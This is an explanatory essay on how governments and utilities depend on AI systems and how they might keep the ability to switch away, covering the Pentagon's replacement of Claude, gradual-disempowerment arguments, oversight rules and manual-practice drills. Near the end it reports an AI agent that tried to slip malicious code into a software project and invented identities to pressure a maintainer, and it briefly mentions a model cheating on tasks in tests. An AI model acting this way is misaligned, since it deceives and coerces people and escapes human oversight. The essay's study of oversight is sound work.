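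The connections took work because large organisations rarely use a model only through a chat window. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

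Suppose a workflow uses a model to list the vehicles mentioned in 200 reports, and a second program plots them on a map. A replacement model might write grid references in a slightly different format, which the second program misreads. If a workflow has five such steps and each works 98% of the time with the new model, the workflow succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Someone has to find and fix the steps that fail, even if the new model is just as capable as the old one.

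Staff also have to unlearn habits. Every model makes its own kinds of mistake, and people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. That would lower the catch rate in the earlier formula for missed errors. If 1,000 summaries contain 20 errors and staff catch 80% of them, four get through. If a new model makes the same number of errors but staff catch only half, ten get through.

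### Conflicting accounts of lost performance

Saunders called the change "a loss of productivity". An official told Reuters that staff were using tools like Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the tasks Claude had done, such as querying large datasets. An IT contractor considered Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But by September Michael was saying that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

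Neither account includes a measured comparison of the models. The contractors and staff were being asked to give up a tool they knew, while Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the move as a success. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude had been on the network. Models improved quickly during those months, so users might have been just as pleased with a newer Claude. A fair test would give both the old model and its replacement the same past tasks, but nobody has published one.

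One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. He blamed the platform's restrictions, since he could not build agents on it or connect it to his inbox. The time difference therefore does not show what the Pentagon lost by dropping Claude.

No published figure gives the government's total cost of switching. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, but that figure doesn't measure what the government spent.

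### Leaving a supplier without leaving AI

The Pentagon replaced its main language model in about seven months, during a war and against the wishes of many users, so its dependence on that supplier was reversible. But it had advantages that another government might lack. Rival companies had models of similar ability and wanted the work. The Pentagon also chose the timetable, and Claude kept running while staff switched. Amodei said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations.

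A sudden loss would have been much harder. Suppose a team of analysts writes 100 summaries a week with a model and could write 40 by hand, so that D = 0.6. If the old model stays until a new one is ready, and the team writes only 80 a week for five weeks while it learns the new one, it loses 100 summaries. If the old model disappears six weeks before the new one arrives, the team loses another 60 a week during the gap, or 460 in all.

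Stanley's estimate suggests that the operations in Iran could have faced such a gap. If it took more than a month just to start switching, losing Anthropic without notice would have been much like having no language models at all for that first month. In Shelby's terms, Claude was "substitutable" with six months' warning, but without warning it would have been "degradable" at best, and only where staff could still do the work by hand.

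Other AI took over Claude's work, so the case does not show that the Pentagon could manage without AI. The only evidence of a return to manual work is that staff did some tasks in Excel, and nobody reported how many tasks there were or how much slower they became. Reuters described AI tools as having become essential to the US military, but the Pentagon has not tested that by switching them all off.

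Use of AI may have grown during the switch. At the September conference, one of Michael's officials told Vincent that he now refuses to see his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. If this practice spreads, the military's D could rise while its dependence on any single company falls.

Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. At the start of the phase-out, the defence company Lockheed Martin predicted "minimal impacts" from losing Claude, since it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

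The switch also left Palantir in place. Its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, at least five times the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. Maven's users can now compare several models, but they use all of them through Palantir's software. Replacing that software would mean moving the data, maps, access rules and links to other systems, so seven months is a poor guide to how long it would take.

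A government that changes supplier to escape one company's limits may also find that the next company wants some of the same ones. OpenAI said it had sought protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's, and it later had to amend its agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### Humphrey and the suppliers behind it

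Britain's Humphrey is a set of AI tools for civil servants that included Redbox, a chatbot, and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. The government built the tools on models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one company withdrew, the government could in principle move its tools to the others' models, so it would start from a better position than the Pentagon did in February 2026. It would still have to retest every prompt. A new model might group consultation responses differently, and ministers could then see different main themes from the same public comments.

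Having three suppliers gives much less protection against a problem that affects them all. All three are subject to American law, so a US restriction on exporting AI services could cut Britain off from all of them at once, and a British minister would have no say in it. The Pentagon dispute shows how quickly a disagreement over terms can lead to an order to stop using a product, although that order came from the customer's side and did not apply to Britain.

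Suppliers may also depend on the same cloud service, meaning the rented data centres on which their models run. Suppose each supplier is out of action on 1% of days for reasons of its own, and each cloud service on 0.1% of days, all independently. A department can then expect this many days without any working model in ten years:

| Suppliers | Each on its own cloud | All on one cloud |
|---|---|---|
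| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 3.7 |

If all the suppliers run on the same cloud, adding a second prevents most of the lost days, but adding a third prevents hardly any more, because almost all the remaining failures are in the cloud itself. The department would gain more by moving one of its two suppliers to a different cloud. Anything else that every model needs, such as the department's login system or its internet connection, limits the benefit of extra suppliers in the same way.

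Secure networks make it harder for a government to spread its risk across suppliers, because it can use only the models it has approved for those networks. This is why Idaho National Laboratory tested Microsoft's tool with a 2024 model. A tool that offers several models can also still depend mostly on one supplier. Three of the four models in Gennai's chat tool, for example, came from Anthropic.

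Departments that share AI suppliers will also compete for the same spare capacity if one supplier fails. Suppose three companies each handle a third of a government's AI work, and each could take on 20% more than usual at short notice. If one fails, the other two can handle only 80% of the total (2/3 × 1.2). A fallback that works when one department rehearses it may therefore fail when every department needs it at the same time.

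A fault can also carry over to a backup, as it did at FirstEnergy in 2003 when the stalled alarm program moved to the backup along with the rest of the work. Two AI tools from different companies could similarly fail together if both run on the same model or draw on the same corrupted database.

An organisation may not know how many of its tools share an AI supplier, because contractors build AI into products they sell under other names. After Hegseth's designation, the Pentagon had to order its contractors to find out how far they relied on Anthropic and report back.

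## Whether dependence on AI could become impossible to reverse

The Pentagon could give up Claude because other companies had models to replace it. But a country that wanted to give up AI altogether would have to replace it with people, who might no longer know how to do the work.

Permanent dependence is not always a problem. A modern city cannot do without electricity, but its residents still elect governments that regulate the power companies. Permanent dependence on AI would be much worse if people had no say over what it did. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish between catastrophes that humanity could recover from and those that would permanently limit its future. They think people could become too dependent on AI even if no AI system behaved badly.

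### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in detail how this might happen. Their argument does not require AI to seize power. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. For governments, the argument has four steps:

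1. AI does more of the state's work.
2. Rivalry penalises governments and companies that hold back.
3. Institutions need people less, so they pay less attention to what people want.
4. People lose the means to correct the course.

The American lists of AI uses and Japan's parliamentary answers are good evidence that governments are giving AI more work. But many of these projects are still pilots, so AI is still far from running the state.

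Rivalry pushes some institutions, especially armies and companies, to adopt AI. This pressure is weaker inside a government because no competitor can put a ministry out of business. Irish departments, for example, have kept their ban on AI-written answers even though members of parliament are sending them far more questions.

Institutions are much less certain to neglect people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $70 billion from taxes on ordinary people's wages and spending. If a general strike halves those taxes, the government loses 35% of its revenue. If it instead collects $300 billion, mostly from AI companies, and only $30 billion from ordinary people, the same strike loses it 5%.

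States also need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did those jobs, that check would disappear unless the designers made the AI refuse unlawful orders too.

However, rentier states are an imperfect guide. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments listen to them because they vote. Their influence may also depend on living among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire one day. No state has yet been able to do without nearly everyone's work, so any claim about how such a state would treat its people is conjecture.

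The evidence is mixed on whether people could lose the means to correct course. Some studies found that individuals lost skills, but none showed that the loss was permanent. Robodebt's managers overrode their own staff for years, but a court case forced the government to admit that the debts were unlawful. For people to lose the means to correct course permanently, courts, elections and the press would all have to weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible conjecture that this could happen because economic power, politics and culture affect one another. For example, a company that grows rich from AI could pay for political influence and use it to grow richer.

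An argument with several steps can be weaker than it looks. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 24% chance (0.7⁴). At 90% for each step, the chance is 66%. Even a 24% chance of permanently losing human control would be alarming.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been very fast so far, but a long pause or a public backlash would give people a chance to change direction.

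### Losing the ability to question a service

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to send every applicant a clear and correct decision within a minute, but nobody the applicants can reach can explain why the rule is written as it is. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) calls this kind of loss "capacity dissolution", in which the service still works but people become less able to explain, challenge or correct it.

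Yao deliberately assumes that AI carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals. Even then, somebody has to choose the goals, decide whose interests count and answer for the result, so making the AI more accurate does not remove the problem.

Capacity dissolution differs from de-skilling because it can happen while specialists keep their skills and citizens keep a formal right of appeal. It can also reinforce itself, because each task AI does well gives people one less occasion to ask how that task should be done and encourages them to hand over more. At first, an agency seems only to get faster. The problem appears when someone needs to explain a decision or refuse to use the system, and by then the agency may have reorganised its work around AI.

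Yao compares dependence on AI with representative democracy. Citizens leave lawmaking to their representatives, but they can still criticise them and vote them out, with help from journalists, opposition parties and courts. If citizens lost those abilities, the country would be democratic "only in name". Similarly, a society can use AI that most people don't understand, as long as some people can build it, others can interpret it, those affected can challenge it and institutions can change it.

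The comparison has limits. Voters can usually replace a politician with someone about as capable, whereas the people who replaced an AI system might be much worse at the job. Many services were hard to question even before AI. Few citizens could challenge how a central bank set interest rates, and a good chatbot might help more of them try. Yao accepts that AI can make expertise more widely available.

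Yao makes a philosophical argument and does not measure any loss. Researchers could test the argument by asking people who had been refused a benefit to correct a realistic error, before and after an agency adopted AI. If fewer people found the reason for the refusal and got the decision changed afterwards, the agency would have become harder to question, even if it made fewer errors overall.

### Why people may stay in control

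The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, with people and organisations keeping most of the control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting organisations to adopt those products happen at different speeds.

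If they are right, gradual disempowerment becomes less likely. Courts and legislatures would have time to respond, and organisations could learn to supervise one system before adopting the next. People would also keep doing much of the work, so institutions would still need them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this view as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan again argued that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI's abilities would. They think existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, for example if AI began to improve itself. Even then, he does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

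Governments' slow budgets and purchasing support this view. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees similar evidence in the job market. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people who expect AI to displace humans would have predicted much higher unemployment by now if they had known what today's AI could do. He admitted he could be proved wrong if AI-run companies began to beat those run by people.

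Slow adoption does not guarantee that people can reverse it. Electricity took decades to spread, and hardly any city could now manage without it. A slow change may also be harder to notice, because an office that loses two experienced people a year loses its expertise without a sharp drop in any one year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that people stay in control while they adopt AI, but whether they do depends on how they use the extra time that slow adoption gives them.

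### The danger of adopting too slowly

*The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay from 2025, argues that the American government is in more danger from using too little AI. It gives three reasons for faster adoption:

- Officials may need AI to respond to AI-driven threats, such as fast cyberattacks, and to check whether advanced models are safe.
- Companies that use AI well could gain money and political influence faster than democratic institutions can keep up.
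- A government that waits may adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with less time for testing and less power to bargain with suppliers.

The essay also argues that the gap can widen even if the government's lag stays constant. Suppose the longest task AI can do doubles every six months, and the government uses models 18 months older than those private companies use. When the companies' AI can do a 16-hour task, the government's can do a 2-hour task. Eighteen months later, the figures are 128 and 16 hours. The companies' AI can still do tasks eight times as long, but the difference has grown from 14 hours to 112.

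The essay cites surveys, now out of date, in which public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans. Gallup has since found no such gap. The essay's warning about rushing to adopt AI does not depend on those surveys. An agency that has five weeks to adopt AI probably can't run the old and new procedures side by side, as it could over five years.

The essay acknowledges that adoption has its own dangers. Whoever controls a government's AI could use it to subvert democracy, rival countries might speed up their own adoption, and officials could become too comfortable with the risks. Besides faster AI procurement, it therefore recommends hiring technical experts and testing high-stakes systems. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan likewise advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

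It is still unclear whether officials who use AI more learn its weaknesses and oversee it better, or just get used to accepting its answers. The American lists of AI uses are not encouraging, because agencies have been adopting AI faster than they document their checks on it.

### When a better adviser deserves trust

If AI gave much better advice than people, refusing to rely on it could also do harm. Suppose officials have to decide whether to evacuate a valley before each of 100 possible floods. The officials get 10 wrong, while an AI gets 2 wrong. If the officials and the AI are never both wrong about the same flood, they disagree 12 times, and the AI is right in 10 of those cases. An official who always overruled the AI would cause avoidable deaths.

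People who support handing more decisions to AI make a similar argument about self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all.

But cars are easier to judge than government policies. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and millions of journeys provide evidence of how often crashes happen. A minister who closes a hospital never sees what would have happened if it had stayed open, and voters may disagree about whether shorter waiting times were worth longer trips to hospital. The argument also assumes that the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people have given it. But even the best model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated on ordinary tasks.

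Heavy reliance on an excellent AI adviser could be reasonable without being permanent. Officials could follow the flood AI's advice almost every time and still keep the authority and skill to replace it. They would need both if a new version performed worse than the last, or if the public wanted a different balance between safety and disruption.

### The dispute of November 2026

The question of handing decisions to AI became a public argument between AI companies on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sources said some employees agreed that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over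 authority.

Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

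Other AI leaders had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

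In July 2025, Altman was already worried that society could come to rely on AI it can't really understand and drift in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished governing from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said his views on such tasks were mixed, because more automation could save many lives, but society might need to limit how far AI builds new AI by itself and slow some uses so that people could adapt to job losses.

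Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject, though Castro reported that he had pointed to essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight.

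Altman, Wang and Amodei all publicly oppose letting AI govern society. But completing a task can be hard to distinguish from governing. An AI that decides which districts lose power during a shortage, for example, is also deciding who suffers. The companies also compete for customers and public support, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only the week before, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies will build.

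*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture, examines how people could keep control of their institutions. Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take over from humans even if they don't want it to, and in the lecture he said he detested the "sense of inevitability". A government that believes a handover is bound to happen has little reason to pay for an alternative.

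### Technical, economic and political irreversibility

A government might be unable to give up AI because nobody can do the work without it, because switching away would cost too much, or because nobody can get the decision to stop made and obeyed. Each of these explanations would require different evidence.

| Kind | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Capable teams with good records and several years to learn still cannot do the work without AI | One team succeeds, even slowly |
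| Economic | Independent estimates show that even a gradual switch would cost more than the country could bear | A similar agency or region switches at a reasonable cost |
| Political | Voters or legislators repeatedly order a withdrawal, and it never happens | Institutions carry out such an order |

A failed exercise would not show that dependence is technically irreversible, because staff who can't do a job this week may be able to relearn it in a year. Sleipner's engineers successfully returned to methods from twenty years earlier. But they may have had colleagues who remembered those methods, and a later generation might have only textbooks to learn from.

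Officials can also exaggerate the cost of switching. The British government argued that rebuilding Universal Credit would cost too much, but a government that wants to keep a system has a reason to make that claim. An independent estimate would have to consider a gradual switch, with the AI still running while people learned the work.

Political irreversibility is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Voters choosing to keep AI because they like it is not enough to count. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is some evidence that governments can still enforce decisions to stop using an AI system, though the Pentagon gave up only one supplier. No government has yet shown any of the three kinds of irreversibility for AI as a whole, and none has seriously tried to give AI up.

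### A grid plan that nobody can reproduce

Suppose a country's electricity planners can safely meet a peak demand of 50 gigawatts. An AI then finds a way to coordinate power stations, batteries and switches so that the same grid can meet 60. Ten years later, demand has grown to 60 gigawatts and the planners are out of practice. Without AI, they can produce a safe plan for only 45. If we measure performance by the gigawatts of demand that can be safely met, D is 1 − 45/60, or 0.25.

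The planners may still be able to check the AI's plan, because testing a plan is often easier than finding one. Suppose the grid has 2,000 important lines and transformers. The planners can use ordinary software to simulate the failure of each one in turn and see whether the grid still works without it. If each simulation takes a second, the test takes 33 minutes. Testing every possible pair of failures takes 1,999,000 simulations, or about six hours on 100 computers.

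These tests would catch many dangerous plans, but they depend on a correct model of the grid and a sensible forecast of demand. Planners also can't use them to decide whom the plan should protect. A plan that cuts power to a rural town before a data centre might pass every test even if nobody at the grid company can explain that choice. Yao describes this loss, which could happen even if the plan worked perfectly.

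The country could still go back. With three years' practice, the planners might recover their old ability to manage 50 gigawatts. Suppose new lines and power stations for the other 10 gigawatts cost $2 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion in total. Spread over ten years and 10 million households, that is $200 per household a year, which is expensive but probably bearable. A sudden loss of the AI would be far worse, because grid operators might have to cut off 15 gigawatts at peak times, a quarter of demand.

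Waiting could make the switch much harder. If demand grows by 2 gigawatts a year and the country can add only 2 gigawatts of capacity a year, the gap never closes, and the switch is impossible unless the country builds faster or uses less electricity. A regulator could watch for this by comparing the two rates every year.

Competition would also make the decision harder, because companies might threaten to move their factories and data centres to a neighbouring country that kept its AI and had cheaper power. The imagined grid therefore fits the argument that AI takes over more work and competition discourages people from taking it back.

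The grid company's case gives less support to the idea that institutions stop listening to people. The company may no longer need many planners, but it still needs customers and a licence from an elected government. Households would lose some influence if data centres came to buy most of the electricity, though they could still vote. The dependence would start to look politically irreversible if voters repeatedly elected governments that promised to build the spare lines, and the company and its largest customers got the work postponed every time.

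## Rules and practices that keep people able to take over

The planners in the imagined grid company could go back to planning by hand only because some of them still knew how. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this knowledge, because it earns them nothing until the AI fails. Regulators can require companies to disclose where they use AI and to let staff overrule it, but staff will overrule it well only if they keep practising the work themselves.

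### New York's order to utilities

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into their use of AI. Utilities must list all their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission will compare those procedures with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Utilities must report twice a year, starting within 60 days, and state the type of model, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

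Utilities were using AI for more of their basic daily work, and the regulators did not know how much they were using it. The regulators considered the systems prone to invented answers, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", any of which could make infrastructure less safe or reliable.

The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so it includes simple outage forecasts as well as chatbots. According to Utility Dive, National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. If the vegetation tool failed, people could look at the drone data themselves. Replacing GridCARE might require engineers who know how to find spare capacity on a crowded network.

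Keeping an inventory takes few resources, and the commission cannot regulate uses it does not know about. But the American federal lists show that a count of uses reveals little about dependence. The reported requirements include no test of whether staff could work without AI. If utilities also had to state how long they could manage without each tool, and when they last tried, the commission would learn something about their ability to work without AI.

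### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's current text of the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems can meet the human oversight rule in Article 14 by building the necessary measures into the system or by specifying measures for the customer to adopt. The measures must be stronger for riskier or more autonomous systems. The customer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

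Article 14's strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 sets no equivalent rule for AI used in power grids.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system used in infrastructure counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's original preamble says these components, such as water-pressure monitors, protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, an AI that planned a country's grid could fall outside the oversight duty because the grid needed it to function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),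 which amended the Act in July, revised the definition and calls for a "targeted" notion of a safety component, so regulators may be reluctant to read the term broadly.

The amendment also postponed the duties. Those for infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment clarified the grace period for some systems already on the market. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

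There is therefore no record yet of how well the duties work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that regulators can easily enforce the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They also argue that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does too little about the ways design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a supplier can add an on-screen warning but can't give reviewers more time, which only the customer controls.

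The effect of human oversight rules depends heavily on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course, but would have to watch them handle a realistic fault to find out whether they would press the button in time.

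### Guidance for industrial control

In December 2025 American and Australian cyber agencies, with partners from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. "Operational technology" means the computers and equipment, including PLCs, that run physical processes. The agencies advise plant owners to learn the risks particular to AI, check that they have a good reason to use it, test it continually, and keep people in charge of safety, with fail-safes in place.

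The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent route back in. They also warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage.

In the pump example, a language model could read the sensor data and suggest that the level sensor was stuck. The float switch would still stop the pump, whatever the model suggested. The plant would respond somewhat more slowly, because a person would have to act on the model's other suggestions.

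Engineers have long used independent safety devices of this kind, and solid experience supports that part of the advice. The agencies' advice on AI itself is newer and mostly untested, and plant owners don't have to follow it.

### When a supplier changes the model

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, lists several ways an AI tool can change without anyone at the utility filing a change request. A supplier may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, an employee may connect the tool to a new data source, or a model update may alter the recommendation an operator sees.

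The text of the North American grid standards largely supports this concern. CIP-010-4, NERC's standard on changes to computer systems, requires utilities to record a baseline for the more important systems. The baseline covers the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change from this baseline.

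If the utility runs a model on its own covered computers, a new version will normally change the software entry in the baseline and trigger the procedure. But if the model runs on the supplier's servers, it can change without altering any entry in the baseline. A new prompt or data source can also leave the baseline unchanged.

When a change does trigger the procedure, CIP-010-4 requires utilities to check that it has not weakened their security controls. That check may not show whether the tool still gives good advice. Many tools fall outside the standard because it covers systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that reviews the next day's maintenance requests probably isn't covered.

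A utility could close much of the gap by keeping 100 past cases with known answers and running them through the tool every week. If an update changed 3% of answers, the utility would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one change. It would also need a contract that let it keep the old version while it investigated.

Keeping the old version is not always safer. In 2023 National Grid adopted updated analysis software in New York and found safety problems that its earlier tools had missed. The software was not described as AI. National Grid re-examined projects and tried to pass significant extra costs to 45 developers in western New York. The Public Service Commission refused in July 2024, according to Hodgson Russ' *Public Service Commission Rejects Utility’s Request to Impose Additional Charges*. A utility that tests an update also needs a plan for decisions it made with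 the old version, including who will pay to correct them.

### What pilots and reactor operators have to practise

For decades, people in aviation and nuclear power have had to practise tasks they rarely perform. American airline pilots must normally have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and have to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator. To keep a licence active, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. Operators also take a practical test every year.

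These rules are based on recent practice rather than years of experience, which fits the finding that recent practice better predicted how precisely airline pilots flew by hand. The rules are weaker evidence than a trial would be. No trial has compared accident rates between trained and untrained reactor operators, and nuclear plants also became safer for other reasons.

The way people practise matters too. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that pilots in a simulator handled emergencies well when these came in the familiar form used in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. Similarly, an office that switches off its AI on the same day every year may only learn how well staff prepare for a shutdown they expect.

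NERC's standard EOP-008 already requires grid operators to test every year whether they could keep working after losing their main control centre, including at least two continuous hours on the backup. A utility could pass this test with the same AI running at both sites. To test whether its staff could work without the AI, it would have to switch the AI off at the backup too.

### Safeguards in the ordinary working week

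Suppose a grid planning office has 12 engineers who do connection studies, which check whether a new power station or large customer would overload the network. With AI, a study takes three engineer-days instead of about seven, so the office completes 20 a week, or 1,000 in a 50-week year.

The office sets aside one study a month for each of its two trainees to do without AI. This adds four days per study, or 96 days a year in total. In the experiments, hints did less harm than answers, which suggests the office could save some of that time by letting the AI question a trainee's work but not do it.

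Many countries and American states already require a qualified engineer to sign certain designs and take responsibility for them. This makes it clear who can refuse a design, but the signature means little if the engineer lacks the time or knowledge to check the work. The engineer's office could ask for a signature on a specific statement, such as "I recalculated the load on the northern line", which a colleague can later verify.

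A human approver who can refuse is sometimes the last barrier to an AI agent's unsanctioned actions. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents took such actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Ampyx Cyber describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

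Staff can write down their own reasoning before consulting the AI. An engineer might spend five minutes noting which power line she expects to overload first, and at roughly what load. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she has to explain why, which makes it harder to accept its answer out of habit. An official could list the options for a minister before asking a chatbot for more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking them to decide first. These reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least, so managers may have to require the practice.

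**Independent recalculation.** Each year engineers choose 100 of the 1,000 studies at random and recalculate the main results by a simpler method, without seeing the AI's answer. At half a day each, this takes 50 days. If 20 of the year's studies contain an error that the recalculation would reveal, the chance of finding at least one is about 88%. If only four do, the chance is about 34%. Because random checks are likely to reveal a common fault but often miss a rare one, the office should still check its most dangerous cases every time.

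A second AI supplier gives the office a backup model, but the office has to run its 100 past cases on both models to keep the backup usable. Having a second supplier also does nothing to maintain the engineers' skills.

**Exit clauses.** A useful contract gives the office notice of model changes, continued service while it moves to another supplier, and its prompts, records and data in a form it can reuse. If retesting takes 90 days and the supplier only has to give 30 days' notice, the office could spend 60 days with an untested tool or no tool. The Pentagon's experience supports such clauses, since Claude kept running while staff switched. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, European banks already need tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. But no clause can keep a bankrupt supplier in business, and a small office may lack the bargaining power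 to get these terms.

### A yearly drill for the planning office

The drill has two parts. The first tests whether engineers would notice if the AI were getting worse. The AI stays on, and over several weeks a supervisor mixes ten altered studies, each with one serious error, into its ordinary drafts. The supervisor keeps the correct versions and makes sure no altered study leaves the office.

In the second part, six of the 12 engineers work without AI for ten working days. The office draws their names by lot, because managers might otherwise pick the most experienced people. Staff know there will be a drill that year but not when. The six lose access to every language model and agent, including those inside other programs and on their phones. They keep their ordinary simulation software and data, because the drill is meant to simulate a loss of AI, not a power cut. The other six work as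 usual, so urgent applications don't have to wait.

Engineers from another company, who don't know which studies come from the drill, judge whether each one meets the normal standard.

| What the office measures | Result that triggers action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the six can start their first manual study | More than one day | Repair the missing files, licences or instructions |
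| Acceptable studies the whole office could finish in a week | Fewer than 10 | Increase manual practice or hire, then repeat the drill within three months |
| Altered studies caught, out of 10 | 6 or fewer | Plant another ten, and give reviewers more time if they fail again |

The office chose the threshold of ten because about ten studies a week are too urgent to postpone for a month. Suppose the six finish nine studies in the two weeks, and eight are acceptable. All 12 engineers would then have finished 16, or eight a week, so:

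D = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6

The office has to act because it could complete only eight studies a week and needs ten, not because of the value of D.

Ten altered studies make a small test. An office that normally catches 80% of such errors would catch six or fewer about 12% of the time by chance, so the office plants a second set before it makes any expensive changes. An office that normally catches only half would still pass, by catching seven or more, about 17% of the time, so managers should also look at the results over several years.

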